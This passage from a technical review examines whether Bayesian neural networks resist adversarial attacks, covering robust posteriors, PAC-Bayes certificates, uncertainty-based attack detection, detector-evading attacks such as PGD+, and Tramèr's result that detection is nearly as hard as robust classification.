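An earlier method tried to make the whole procedure Bayesian. Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, were concerned that training against the worst case within a fixed budget leaves a network exposed to stronger attacks. They put a probability distribution on the attacked data as well as on the weights, and used a sampler that alternates between the two. In simplified form, with L for the loss and c for the cost of changing the data from D to D̃, its two steps draw from

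$$p(\tilde D \mid w, D) \propto e^{L(w,\tilde D) - c(\tilde D, D)}, \qquad p(w \mid \tilde D) \propto e^{-L(w,\tilde D)}\,p(w)$$

The first step favours attacked data with a high loss, and the second favours weights with a low loss on those data. Drawing each variable in turn, given the current value of the other, is called Gibbs sampling. It is valid if both conditional distributions come from a single joint distribution. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) prove in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that these two distributions do not.

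Suppose, for example, that the weights have two possible settings, each with its own weak spot, and the attacker can target only one weak spot at a time. Given the weights, the attacker targets their weak spot with probability 0.9. Given the attack, the learner switches to the setting that resists it with probability 0.9. The attack therefore hits the weak spot 90% of the time under the attacker's rule but only 10% of the time under the learner's, so no joint distribution satisfies both. One can still run the sampler, but the share of hits depends on whether one counts them after the attacker's move or the learner's.

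The same conflict appears in the formulas. If a joint distribution existed, the ratio of the two conditionals would be the product of a factor that depends only on the data and a factor that depends only on the weights. Because the ratio contains e^{2L}, the loss L would have to be the sum of a function of the data and a function of the weights, and the data would then have no influence on which weights fit best.

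A referee raised this question in the NIPS reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), writing that the paper lacked an analysis of the joint posterior, that readers could not tell what distribution the algorithm converges to, and that the algorithm might not converge at all. The referee also noted the method's similarity to Bayesian GANs, which use the same kind of alternating sampler for a network that generates data and another that distinguishes generated data from real data.

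In *Bayesian GANs* (2018), the statistics blogger Xi'an tried the Bayesian GAN scheme on a toy problem with one parameter for each player and found that it did not converge. This is weaker evidence about Ye and Zhu's method, because the toy problem used flat priors, which can on their own prevent a sampler from converging.

An inconsistent sampler can still produce a useful ensemble. The referees described the gains on FashionMNIST and traffic signs as slight, and one noticed slightly worse results than the baselines at small budgets.

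### A posterior from an adversarial loss

One reply to Feng and colleagues is to give up the ordinary posterior and state exactly what replaces it. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimises the average negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior. Generalised Bayesian inference allows any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood, and the minimiser is then known as a Gibbs posterior. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* uses the worst-case loss within the budget:

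$$q_\varepsilon(w) \propto p(w)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i+\delta_i, w)\big]\Big)$$

The paper argues for generalising because researchers often choose priors and likelihoods for convenience, especially in large models, and because many common likelihoods are not robust. The adversarial objective now has a definite target, and a better approximation would come closer to it.

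However, the worst-case term is not a likelihood, because its values for all possible labels need not add up to 1. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the label is the first class, the attacker lowers its probability to 0.7, and if the label is the second, the attacker lowers its probability to 0.05. The two worst-case values add up to only 0.75. The paper's appendix acknowledges that applying the attack before normalising would give a true likelihood and therefore standard Bayesian inference, but leaves that option for later work because the resulting loss is not immediately tractable.

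The certified training method of Wicker and others (2021) is a borderline case. It averages the class probabilities under attack over a distribution of budgets and uses the result as a likelihood. *Generalization Certificates* describes this as a standard likelihood inside Bayesian inference. Feng and colleagues say it only looks like approximate Bayesian inference, because changing the objective biases the solution away from the best approximation to the posterior.

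### What the robust posterior measures

Linear regression shows the effect on uncertainty exactly. If the attacker may change an input by a total length of ε (the ℓ2 norm), the prediction w · x can move by at most ε‖w‖. The attacker moves it away from the label, so with noise variance σ² the loss is, up to a constant,

$$\ell_\varepsilon(w, x, y) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2$$

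Expanding the square gives a penalty of ε²‖w‖² for every training example. A prior also favours small weights, but its influence fades as data accumulate, whereas the total penalty grows with the number of examples.

In a linear model with one standard Gaussian input, a true slope of 1, a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary posterior concentrates at a slope of 1 with unlimited data, while the robust posterior concentrates at about 0.917. With 10,000 examples, the robust posterior's standard deviation is about 0.01, so it gives almost no probability to the true slope, which is more than eight standard deviations from its centre. The effect on predictions is small. Using the robust posterior instead of the ordinary one raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.007 on clean inputs and lowers it from 1.170 to 1.162 under attack.

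This definition is more cleanly Bayesian, but it has another drawback for a BNN. It takes the worst perturbation separately for each set of weights, as if the attacker knew which weights the network would draw. A real attacker has to choose one perturbation for the whole distribution, as in Adv-BNN's objective. The robust posterior does not favour sets of weights that fail on different perturbations, although this variety is one of the main reasons for using random weights and IG-BNN's robustness seems to come largely from it.

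### PAC-Bayes certificates

*Generalization Certificates* also proves limits on how badly the robust posterior can do on new data. It uses PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let r(w) be the average loss on N training examples and R(w) the expected loss on new ones. With probability at least 1 − β, every distribution q satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log(1/\beta)}{N} + \psi$$

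where ψ depends on how widely the loss can vary. If r and R are adversarial losses, the robust posterior is the distribution that makes the right-hand side smallest. This is a real argument for it, and it does not require the robust posterior to be a correct statement of belief. The certificate also covers the mean prediction, because the average of the worst-case losses is at least as large as the worst-case loss of the average prediction.

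The paper's certificates are loose. The bound on ψ does not shrink as N grows. In the paper's synthetic experiment, the inputs have five features, the noise variance is 1/9 and the prior variance is 0.01. If the inputs have a mean squared length of 1 and ε is 0.1, the bound on ψ is about 7.6, whereas the true weights have an expected loss of about 0.3 on clean data. The theorem for equal training and test budgets also requires a narrow prior, with a variance below about 0.055 in this example. The paper acknowledges that the bounds may look conservative and presents them as the first rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial robustness.

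The experiments covered seven regression data sets, with standardised inputs and ε = 0.1. They used an adaptive form of HMC for sampling, which should be accurate for such small linear models. The robust posterior had a lower adversarial loss than the ordinary posterior on all seven data sets. The largest reduction was on Abalone, from 1.254 to 1.218. The smallest, on Air Foil, was 0.002, which is less than the variation between seeds. Loss on clean data was slightly higher on five of the seven.

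These results support the robust posterior over the ordinary one. But the paper does not compare the robust posterior with a single set of adversarially trained weights, so the results do not show that keeping a distribution over weights adds anything.

### Bayesian inference as an adversarial game

One result seems to connect Bayesian inference with robustness directly. Husain and Knoblauch (2022), in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, start from the same minimisation problem and derive its dual, an equivalent problem in which an adversary appears. For the ordinary KL divergence, a standard identity gives a version of this game:

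$$\min_q\big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\} = \min_q\max_h\big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)+h(w)] - \log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{h(w)}]\big\}$$

The adversary chooses a function h and adds h(w) to the loss of each set of weights. The last term penalizes the adversary more for raising the loss of weights that are likely under the prior than for raising the loss of unlikely ones. The adversary can easily hurt a learner who puts all the probability on one set of weights, so it is better to spread the probability out. Husain and Knoblauch conclude that Bayesian and similar methods are adversarially robust.

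This adversary changes the loss function rather than the image. Robustness to such changes may help explain why Bayesian methods cope with a badly specified loss, but it does not limit the effect of altering the pixels. The result applies to standard Bayesian inference on clean data, and Feng and colleagues used PGD to break BNNs trained to approximate that inference.

### A random model of the attacker

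Arce and colleagues answer the objection differently, by including the attacker in the probability model. Their "adversarial channel" p(x′ | x, w) gives the probability that an attacker who knows the weights turns a clean input x into x′. The label then depends on x′, and averaging over everything the attacker might do gives the likelihood

$$r_w(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\,p(x' \mid x, w)\,dx'$$

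The robust posterior is p(w) multiplied by r_w(y_i | x_i) for every training example. The data are the original images and labels, which stay fixed. The attacked images are unobserved, and the integral averages over them. If the channel depends only on x and w, r_w sums to 1 over the labels, and Bayes' rule applies as usual. This fully answers Feng and colleagues' objection.

The integral usually has no closed form, so Arce and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the ELBO:

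$$\tilde F(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x'_i \mid x_i, w}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x'_i, w)\big]\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The exact ELBO has the logarithm outside the inner average. Moving it inside gives a bound whose gradient can be estimated without bias from one randomly drawn attack per image. If q is unrestricted, the q that maximizes this bound is provably again a Gibbs posterior.

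The tractable version therefore replaces the model's likelihood with a bound whose label probabilities need not sum to 1. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker leaves an image alone half the time. The true class has a probability of 0.9 without an attack and 0.1 with one. The exact likelihood is the average, 0.5 for each label. The bound uses the geometric mean instead, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each label, so the total is only 0.6. The bound is more pessimistic than the model, which may be useful in a defence, but its optimum is not the posterior that the model defines.

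Adversarial training, the min–max problem of Mądry and colleagues, is a limiting case of the framework in which the channel always produces the worst input within the budget, the prior is flat, and only the most probable weights are kept. If one keeps the whole distribution over weights but leaves the channel deterministic, the result is the robust posterior from *Generalization Certificates*.

This limit requires an attacker who knows the true label, but in the model the label is generated only after the attack. Arce and colleagues allow this for training because the labels are available then. But the likelihood again doesn't sum to 1, for the same reason as in the example with 0.7 and 0.05. The attacks in their experiments also use the label, including those from a network trained to generate attacks. An attacker who used the label predicted by the network under attack would fit the model,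 and Feng and colleagues already use predicted labels in one of their attacks.

The model also assumes that the label depends on the altered image, whereas in a real attack a 7 is still a 7 after the attacker changes its pixels. Arce and colleagues have a second model for that case, which trains on clean data and estimates the original image from a possibly attacked one. In practice, it averages the network's predictions on stored training images, weighting each by how likely the attacker would have been to turn that image into the one received. With 100 stored images and five draws of the weights, this took about 2.5 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary prediction.

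### The experiments on MNIST

Arce and colleagues trained convolutional BNNs with variational inference and attacked them with an ℓ2 budget of 2, which is about 0.07 of the brightness range per pixel when spread evenly over an MNIST image. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average negative log-likelihood, which is high when a network is confidently wrong.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 50-step PGD | Clean loss | Loss under PGD |
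|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training baseline | 87 | 44 | 14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Same, with noise added to the attack | 96 | 81 | 67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 86 | 70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacker | 96 | 81 | 60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Inferring the clean image | 89 | 83 | 81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The mixture used clean images with random noise 40% of the time and noisy one-step attacks on three losses the rest of the time. All its attacks had a budget of 1, half the test budget. Training on the mixture took 4.7 milliseconds per batch, compared with 2.5 for ordinary training. The learned attacker is a second network that takes an image and its label, produces a random perturbation, and is trained to raise the classifier's loss. Half the images in its training batches were clean. Without these clean images, accuracy on clean digits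 was only 59%.

The mixture scored 70% and the baseline 14%, but the baseline trains on one-step attacks instead of PGD, and it is weak even for a network trained that way. Such networks, when they remain vulnerable to PGD, usually do well against the one-step attack, but this one was only 44% accurate under it. Although half its training images were clean, its clean loss was more than 20 times that of the undefended network. Under an attack on its uncertainty, it was 79% accurate, compared with 89% for the undefended network. Something probably went wrong in training, and a properly tuned baseline might close much of the gap.

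The differences among the better defences are also uncertain. The standard deviations are across three test sets, not repeated training runs, and the 67% result has a standard deviation of six points. The comparison also lacks a network trained with random noise alone, which would show how much the attacks themselves contribute.

Arce and colleagues also tested whether the networks could use their uncertainty to decline difficult inputs. They combined MNIST digits with FashionMNIST clothing, attacked both, and discarded the half with the highest entropy. The mixture and the learned attacker gave the best accuracy on the remaining images at every attack strength. This experiment partly provides the tests of uncertainty that Feng and colleagues had asked for.

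### The experiments on regression

The regression results give the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) on clean inputs and under PGD, again with a budget of 2.

| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | California, clean | California, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training baseline | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
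| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

On wine quality and energy efficiency, both new defences prevent very large errors while barely increasing error on clean data. The results on California house prices, which appear only in the appendix, are much less favourable. Under PGD, the mixture had a larger error than the undefended network, and the learned attacker improved on the undefended network by only 0.02 while making clean predictions considerably worse. The baseline's error under attack was about four times the undefended network's, another sign that it is a poor proxy for adversarial training.

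It is also hard to tell how much of the stability comes from networks that have learned to ignore their inputs. No attack can change the output of a model that always predicts the average, and the tables don't include that model's error.

Arce and colleagues report that the mixture also beat their adversarial training baseline on CIFAR-10, including with an 18-layer residual network. But the MNIST and regression comparisons include only Bayesian networks. The missing control, which follows from the framework, is to train a single set of weights on the same mixture of attacks, tune it as carefully as the BNN, and compare both with a deterministic network trained against PGD.

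## Whether a network's uncertainty gives adversarial inputs away

A BNN that misclassifies an attacked image could still be useful if its uncertainty were high. In selective prediction, the user accepts predictions whose uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the other images to a person. This is less demanding than robust accuracy, which requires the BNN to classify attacked images correctly. Adversarial images may lie away from the training data, where networks drawn from the posterior should give different predictions, making the uncertainty high.

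### Disagreement between dropout passes

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured how much the class probabilities varied. They combined this variance with a density estimate, which is high when an image's activations in the last hidden layer are similar to those of training images of the predicted class. A simple classifier using both numbers separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean or noisy one, so guessing scores 50%.

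Their own results showed that variance alone can miss adversarial inputs. They used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. When BIM stopped at the first misclassification, the variance across dropout passes rose for 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images. When it continued well past that point for a fixed number of steps, the variance rose for only 4.0%. The combined detector still worked, because the density estimate fell for 98.8% of images.

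In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) tested four kinds of BNN on MNIST, including Bayes by Backprop and Monte Carlo dropout. They attacked the loss of the mean prediction, which several later papers failed to do. Total and epistemic uncertainty were both well above their values on clean digits, and Rawat et al. concluded that BNNs could be considered for detecting attacks. But they used only FGSM, which takes a single step and may leave an image where the network is undecided. An iterated attack can continue until the network is confident in a wrong class.

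### Attacks that make the draws agree

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, including Feinman and colleagues' detector based on dropout variance. On MNIST, this detector caught 96% of the images produced by FGSM and another early attack, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which was not adapted to evade the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

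Their first attempt to evade the detector failed. They treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and attacked the classifier and the detector as one function, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They blamed the variance term, which is computed from probabilities and is badly scaled for gradient descent. They then left the variance out of the attack altogether. Fixing K random choices of which units to drop gives K ordinary networks with class scores Z_j, and the new attack looked for a small change that would make all of them choose the same wrong class t:

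$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

If every network confidently chooses t, the passes agree and the variance is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. An attacker who averages over weight draws to get a reliable gradient is therefore already close to defeating the detector, because a perturbation that works on every draw also removes the disagreement between them.

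The detector did force attacks to use larger perturbations. Their average length rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people could begin to notice them, and fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, a perturbation of that length would change each by about five brightness steps, within the usual limit of eight, but this attack does not spread its changes evenly. Carlini and Wagner called dropout variance the only defence in their study that was "not completely broken" and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

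Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, give some evidence that the failure is not due to dropout being a crude approximation to the posterior. They attacked Gaussian process classifiers, whose uncertainty varies more smoothly than a BNN's, on spam and on pairs of classes from MNIST and FashionMNIST. They searched for the smallest change that made the classifier about 95% confident in the wrong class without raising its uncertainty above that of the original input.

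The attack succeeded on every input, though the confidence often ended just short of the target. Keeping the uncertainty low required only slightly larger perturbations. For telling 3s from 8s, their average length rose from 0.029 to 0.030. When Grosse and colleagues tried the same inputs on a BNN, it misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. The BNN had usually been uncertain when it misclassified images made by attacking an ordinary network. The tasks were small, with only two classes and 750 training examples for the Gaussian process, but the attacker did not need the BNN's weights.

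### Smith and Gal's cats and dogs

Gal and Smith's theory requires epistemic uncertainty to rise quickly as inputs move away from the training data. In a companion paper, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argued that a detector should use epistemic uncertainty rather than total entropy, because entropy is also high for ordinary but ambiguous images.

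They tested this on images halfway between two MNIST digits. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives an image that looks like neither, and both entropy and epistemic uncertainty were high for these images. Averaging the digits' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, gives a realistic but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for these too, but epistemic uncertainty was low.

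They also explained why the variance used by Feinman and colleagues works as a substitute for epistemic uncertainty. To leading order, epistemic uncertainty equals the variance of the class probabilities, summed over classes. If one draw gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the summed variance is 0.32 and the exact epistemic uncertainty is 0.37 nats.

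However, an attacker can lower both measures at once. Epistemic uncertainty is part of the total entropy, which falls when an attack makes the mean prediction more confident in one class. If there are two classes and the mean prediction gives the wrong one a probability of 0.99, the total entropy is 0.08 bits, so epistemic uncertainty can be at most 0.08 bits. Smith and Gal point out this limit themselves.

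Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs and a 50-layer residual network, with dropout only before the newly trained final layer. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives AUCs for an attack budget of five brightness steps, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The momentum method is a variant of BIM.

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Epistemic uncertainty |
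|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BIM | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum method | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Only epistemic uncertainty did better than guessing. Entropy's AUC of 0.07 means the network was almost always more confident about attacked images than about normal ones. A detector that flagged the most confident answers would have had an AUC of 0.93, but an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack earlier.

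In all six settings in Smith and Gal's table, the attack changed the label more often with dropout on than off. For BIM at the smaller budget, for example, it did so in 90% of cases with dropout and 76% without. These results do not support their statement that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones, though they did not claim that dropout is a convincing defence.

### What the code had measured

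Feng and colleagues examined the code for this experiment and found two faults in the detection test, in addition to the double softmax that weakened the attack. One was that the code left the batch normalisation layers in training mode. These layers rescale their inputs by a mean and a variance, which come from the current batch of images during training but should stay fixed at test time. Clean, attacked and noisy images went through the network separately, so the output for an image depended partly on which group it was in.

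The other fault was that the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they covered a range of about 255. This erased most of the images' content and left them looking much alike. The draws gave nearly the same predictions for them, so their epistemic uncertainty was very low, and the detector classified them as normal.

These images could explain the reported AUC almost by themselves. Suppose half of the normal images are nearly blank, and these all score below every attacked image. If the detector can only guess on the other half, its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, slightly above the best figure in the table. The low AUCs for entropy suggest that the draws gave similar, uncertain predictions for the blank images, which would give those images high entropy but little epistemic uncertainty.

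After correcting the faults, Feng and colleagues found that rejecting uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest, and that epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. They measured accuracy after rejection instead of the AUC, so they gave no corrected value to compare with 0.73. When gradients began to shrink in a 40-step attack, the team first attacked the network with dropout switched off, then lowered the uncertainty of the full BNN. This reduced accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector.

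### PGD+

Feng and colleagues built a similar two-stage attack for their own BNNs and called it PGD+. It begins with 40 steps of mean-prediction PGD, which cause the misclassification. From there, it takes another 40 steps that lower the entropy H of the mean prediction, still within the budget around the original image:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y\mid x^{t},w_i)\Big)\Big)\Big)$$

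The order of the stages matters because, with two classes, lowering the entropy raises the probability of whichever class is already ahead. Starting from the clean image, this would usually make the BNN more confident in the correct answer. But if the wrong class has reached a probability of 0.7 after the first stage, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and lowering it moves that probability towards 1.

The attack uses the label the BNN predicts for the clean image, so the attacker does not need to know the true label. Feng and colleagues found PGD+ stronger than 80 steps aimed either at accuracy alone or at a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

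### Average selective accuracy

To score a detector, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99% and called the result average selective accuracy.

Suppose the BNN is right about every clean image and wrong about every attacked one. Random rejection then scores 50%. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% for a perfect detector, which rejects all the attacked images first, and 12.5% for the worst possible one, which rejects all the clean images first. Both figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line until half the images are gone. But accuracy is a share of the images that remain, so for a perfect detector it is

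$$A(r) = \frac{0.5}{1-r} \qquad \text{for } r \le 0.5$$

At r = 0.25 this is 67%, whereas a straight line would give 75%. The exact average is 84.4% for a perfect detector and 15.6% for the worst one. Some of the results are therefore worse than they first appear.

The table gives the scores in per cent, with the same budgets as in the accuracy tests. In the last three columns, the attacker tries to make the BNN confident about images from a different data set, which belong to none of the BNN's classes.

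| Data | Network | Attacked images: FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | Other data set: no attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| MNIST | Variational | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 48.2 | 18.0 |
| MNIST | Function-space | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
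| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.1 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 46.5 | 16.8 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

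Uncertainty is a useful signal of FGSM attacks for every network, as Rawat and colleagues had found. Some FGSM scores are above 84.4% because the BNN still classifies many of the attacked images correctly.

Under PGD, the BNNs trained with every method except HMC are less uncertain about their wrong predictions on attacked images than about their correct predictions on clean ones, so rejecting uncertain images mostly discards correct predictions. Ordinary PGD accounts for most of this effect, although it isn't designed to evade detection. The second stage of PGD+ lowers some scores much further, but for dropout on MNIST the score is slightly higher than under PGD.

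### The exception for HMC

On MNIST, HMC scores 63.2% at detection under PGD and 60.2% under PGD+, compared with 50% for random rejection. The lower score is about 30% of the way from random rejection to perfect detection, which is too weak to rely on. Still, Feng and colleagues are wrong about this case when they write that all methods fail at detection and come quite close to the minimum. On FashionMNIST, HMC drops below 50%, though it still does much better than the other methods.

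Defenders of BNNs could take this as a sign that approximating the posterior more closely gives more reliable uncertainty estimates. Feng and colleagues say they expected the approximate methods to do worse than HMC on these measures. But the doubts about this HMC network apply here too, since its draws may have covered only a small part of the posterior.

A simpler explanation is that the HMC network was less confident about everything. Nearly all of its accepted answers on clean MNIST digits were right, but their average negative log-likelihood was 0.20, compared with 0.02 or less for the other methods. Forty steps may be too few to make such a network confident in a wrong class. Running PGD+ for several hundred steps would help show whether the 60% is real.

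The comparison also doesn't include a deterministic network. These detectors use total entropy, which can be computed for any classifier, so a deterministic network could reject uncertain images in the same way. Without a deterministic network's score, we can't tell whether the Bayesian part of the uncertainty helped or harmed detection.

The test also uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images, which makes its results easier to interpret than they would be in most real uses. If one image in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate raises about 50 false alarms for every attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate, which average selective accuracy doesn't measure.

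### Images from another data set

BNNs are often used to detect inputs that belong to none of their training classes, such as a photograph of a coat given to a digit classifier. The last three columns of the table cover this case. The MNIST networks received FashionMNIST images, the FashionMNIST networks received digits, and the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers. Every prediction on these images counts as wrong.

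Without an attack, the MNIST networks scored about 84%, almost the highest possible. Feng and colleagues then changed only the foreign images, using PGD to lower the networks' uncertainty about them. All three CIFAR-10 networks fell to about 15.3%, almost the lowest possible score, which means they rejected nearly all the genuine CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers. HMC again did best, but even its scores were slightly below those of random rejection.

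This result holds even when the attacker has no misclassification to hide. An out-of-distribution image has no correct class to move away from, so the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget to make the BNN confident in any class. On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered the function-space network's score only from 80.5% to 78.2%.

### Choosing what the network predicts

PGD+ can only make the BNN more confident. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* treats uncertainty attacks more generally, for regression as well as classification. The attacker chooses a target distribution π_A over the outputs and looks for an altered input x′, within the budget, that brings the BNN's prediction close to it:

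$$\min_{x'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x',D)\big)$$

With a target that gives every class the same probability, this makes a BNN unsure about a clean image. With all the probability on one class, it makes the BNN confident. The gradient is an average, over outputs y drawn from the target, of

$$-\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla_{x'}\,p(y\mid x',w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big]}$$

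Estimating the numerator and denominator from the same few weight draws gives a biased estimate of the ratio, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Mean-prediction PGD has the same bias. The paper removes it by randomly varying the number of draws and weighting the results so that the errors cancel on average.

The image experiment used a very small variational BNN, with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained on MNIST digits, and used images of letters as out-of-distribution data. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly, nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters. An attacker could therefore also make a system that rejects uncertain inputs reject valid ones, which is not a goal of PGD+.

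The regression experiments help explain when uncertainty is easy to change. In a linear model with two independent inputs and 1,000 data points, nearly all the predictive variance was noise in the output, which the attacker couldn't influence through the inputs. With ten data points, the attacker could raise the variance by moving the inputs away from the training data. The attack also worked with 1,000 points when the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98. Such data lie close to a line and give little information about how the output changes perpendicular to it, so moving the inputs off the line raises the epistemic uncertainty.

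The off-surface argument predicts this behaviour, which also shows why the argument is not enough for detection. Moving off the surface in an arbitrary direction may raise the uncertainty, but an attacker can search for directions that do not raise it.

Attacks on uncertainty also work against other methods. According to Feng and colleagues, *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that changes the confidence of deterministic and dropout networks without changing their predictions. It makes correct answers less certain and wrong answers more certain, but the attacker has to know the true labels. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper in which Kopetzki and others broke both the accuracy and the detection of foreign inputs in Dirichlet-based models, which are single networks that output a distribution over class probabilities.

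### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

The failures so far concern particular detectors, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that detection is easier than robust classification. A detector is robust on an image x at budget ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. Tramèr shows that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on x at budget ε/2.

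To classify a possibly altered input x̂, the new classifier

1. runs the detector on x̂ and returns its answer if it gives one;
2. otherwise searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the answer for that input.

If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted input the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The detector classifies every accepted input in that range correctly, so the answer is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

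The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the result helps judge whether detection claims are plausible but does not provide a practical defence. Tramèr argues that strong detection claims are no more believable because of this slowness, since nobody knows how to use extra computing time to gain this kind of robustness, and the amount of training data seems to limit it more than computing time does. The construction needs no more data than the detector did.

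A detector that is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, when the best known figure without extra data was about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough, and later attacks broke many of the detectors completely.

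A claim of 90% accuracy at 4/255 would be less surprising now than it was in 2021, though still ambitious. The top RobustBench entry of April 2026 scores 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% at 8/255, so its accuracy at 4/255 must be between those figures. The same claim would still be very surprising for a BNN trained only on clean images.

The theorem doesn't imply that a BNN with low robust accuracy is a bad detector, because the classifier constructed in the theorem is different from the BNN's mean prediction and could in principle be robust where the mean prediction is not. It also doesn't rule out partial detection of the kind HMC achieved on MNIST, which implies nothing remarkable about classification.

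### Adversarial training and uncertainty

Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, where the detector rejects any input whose predicted class changes somewhere within ε/2. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. Adversarial training can therefore help with detection by making predictions more stable, rather than through epistemic uncertainty.

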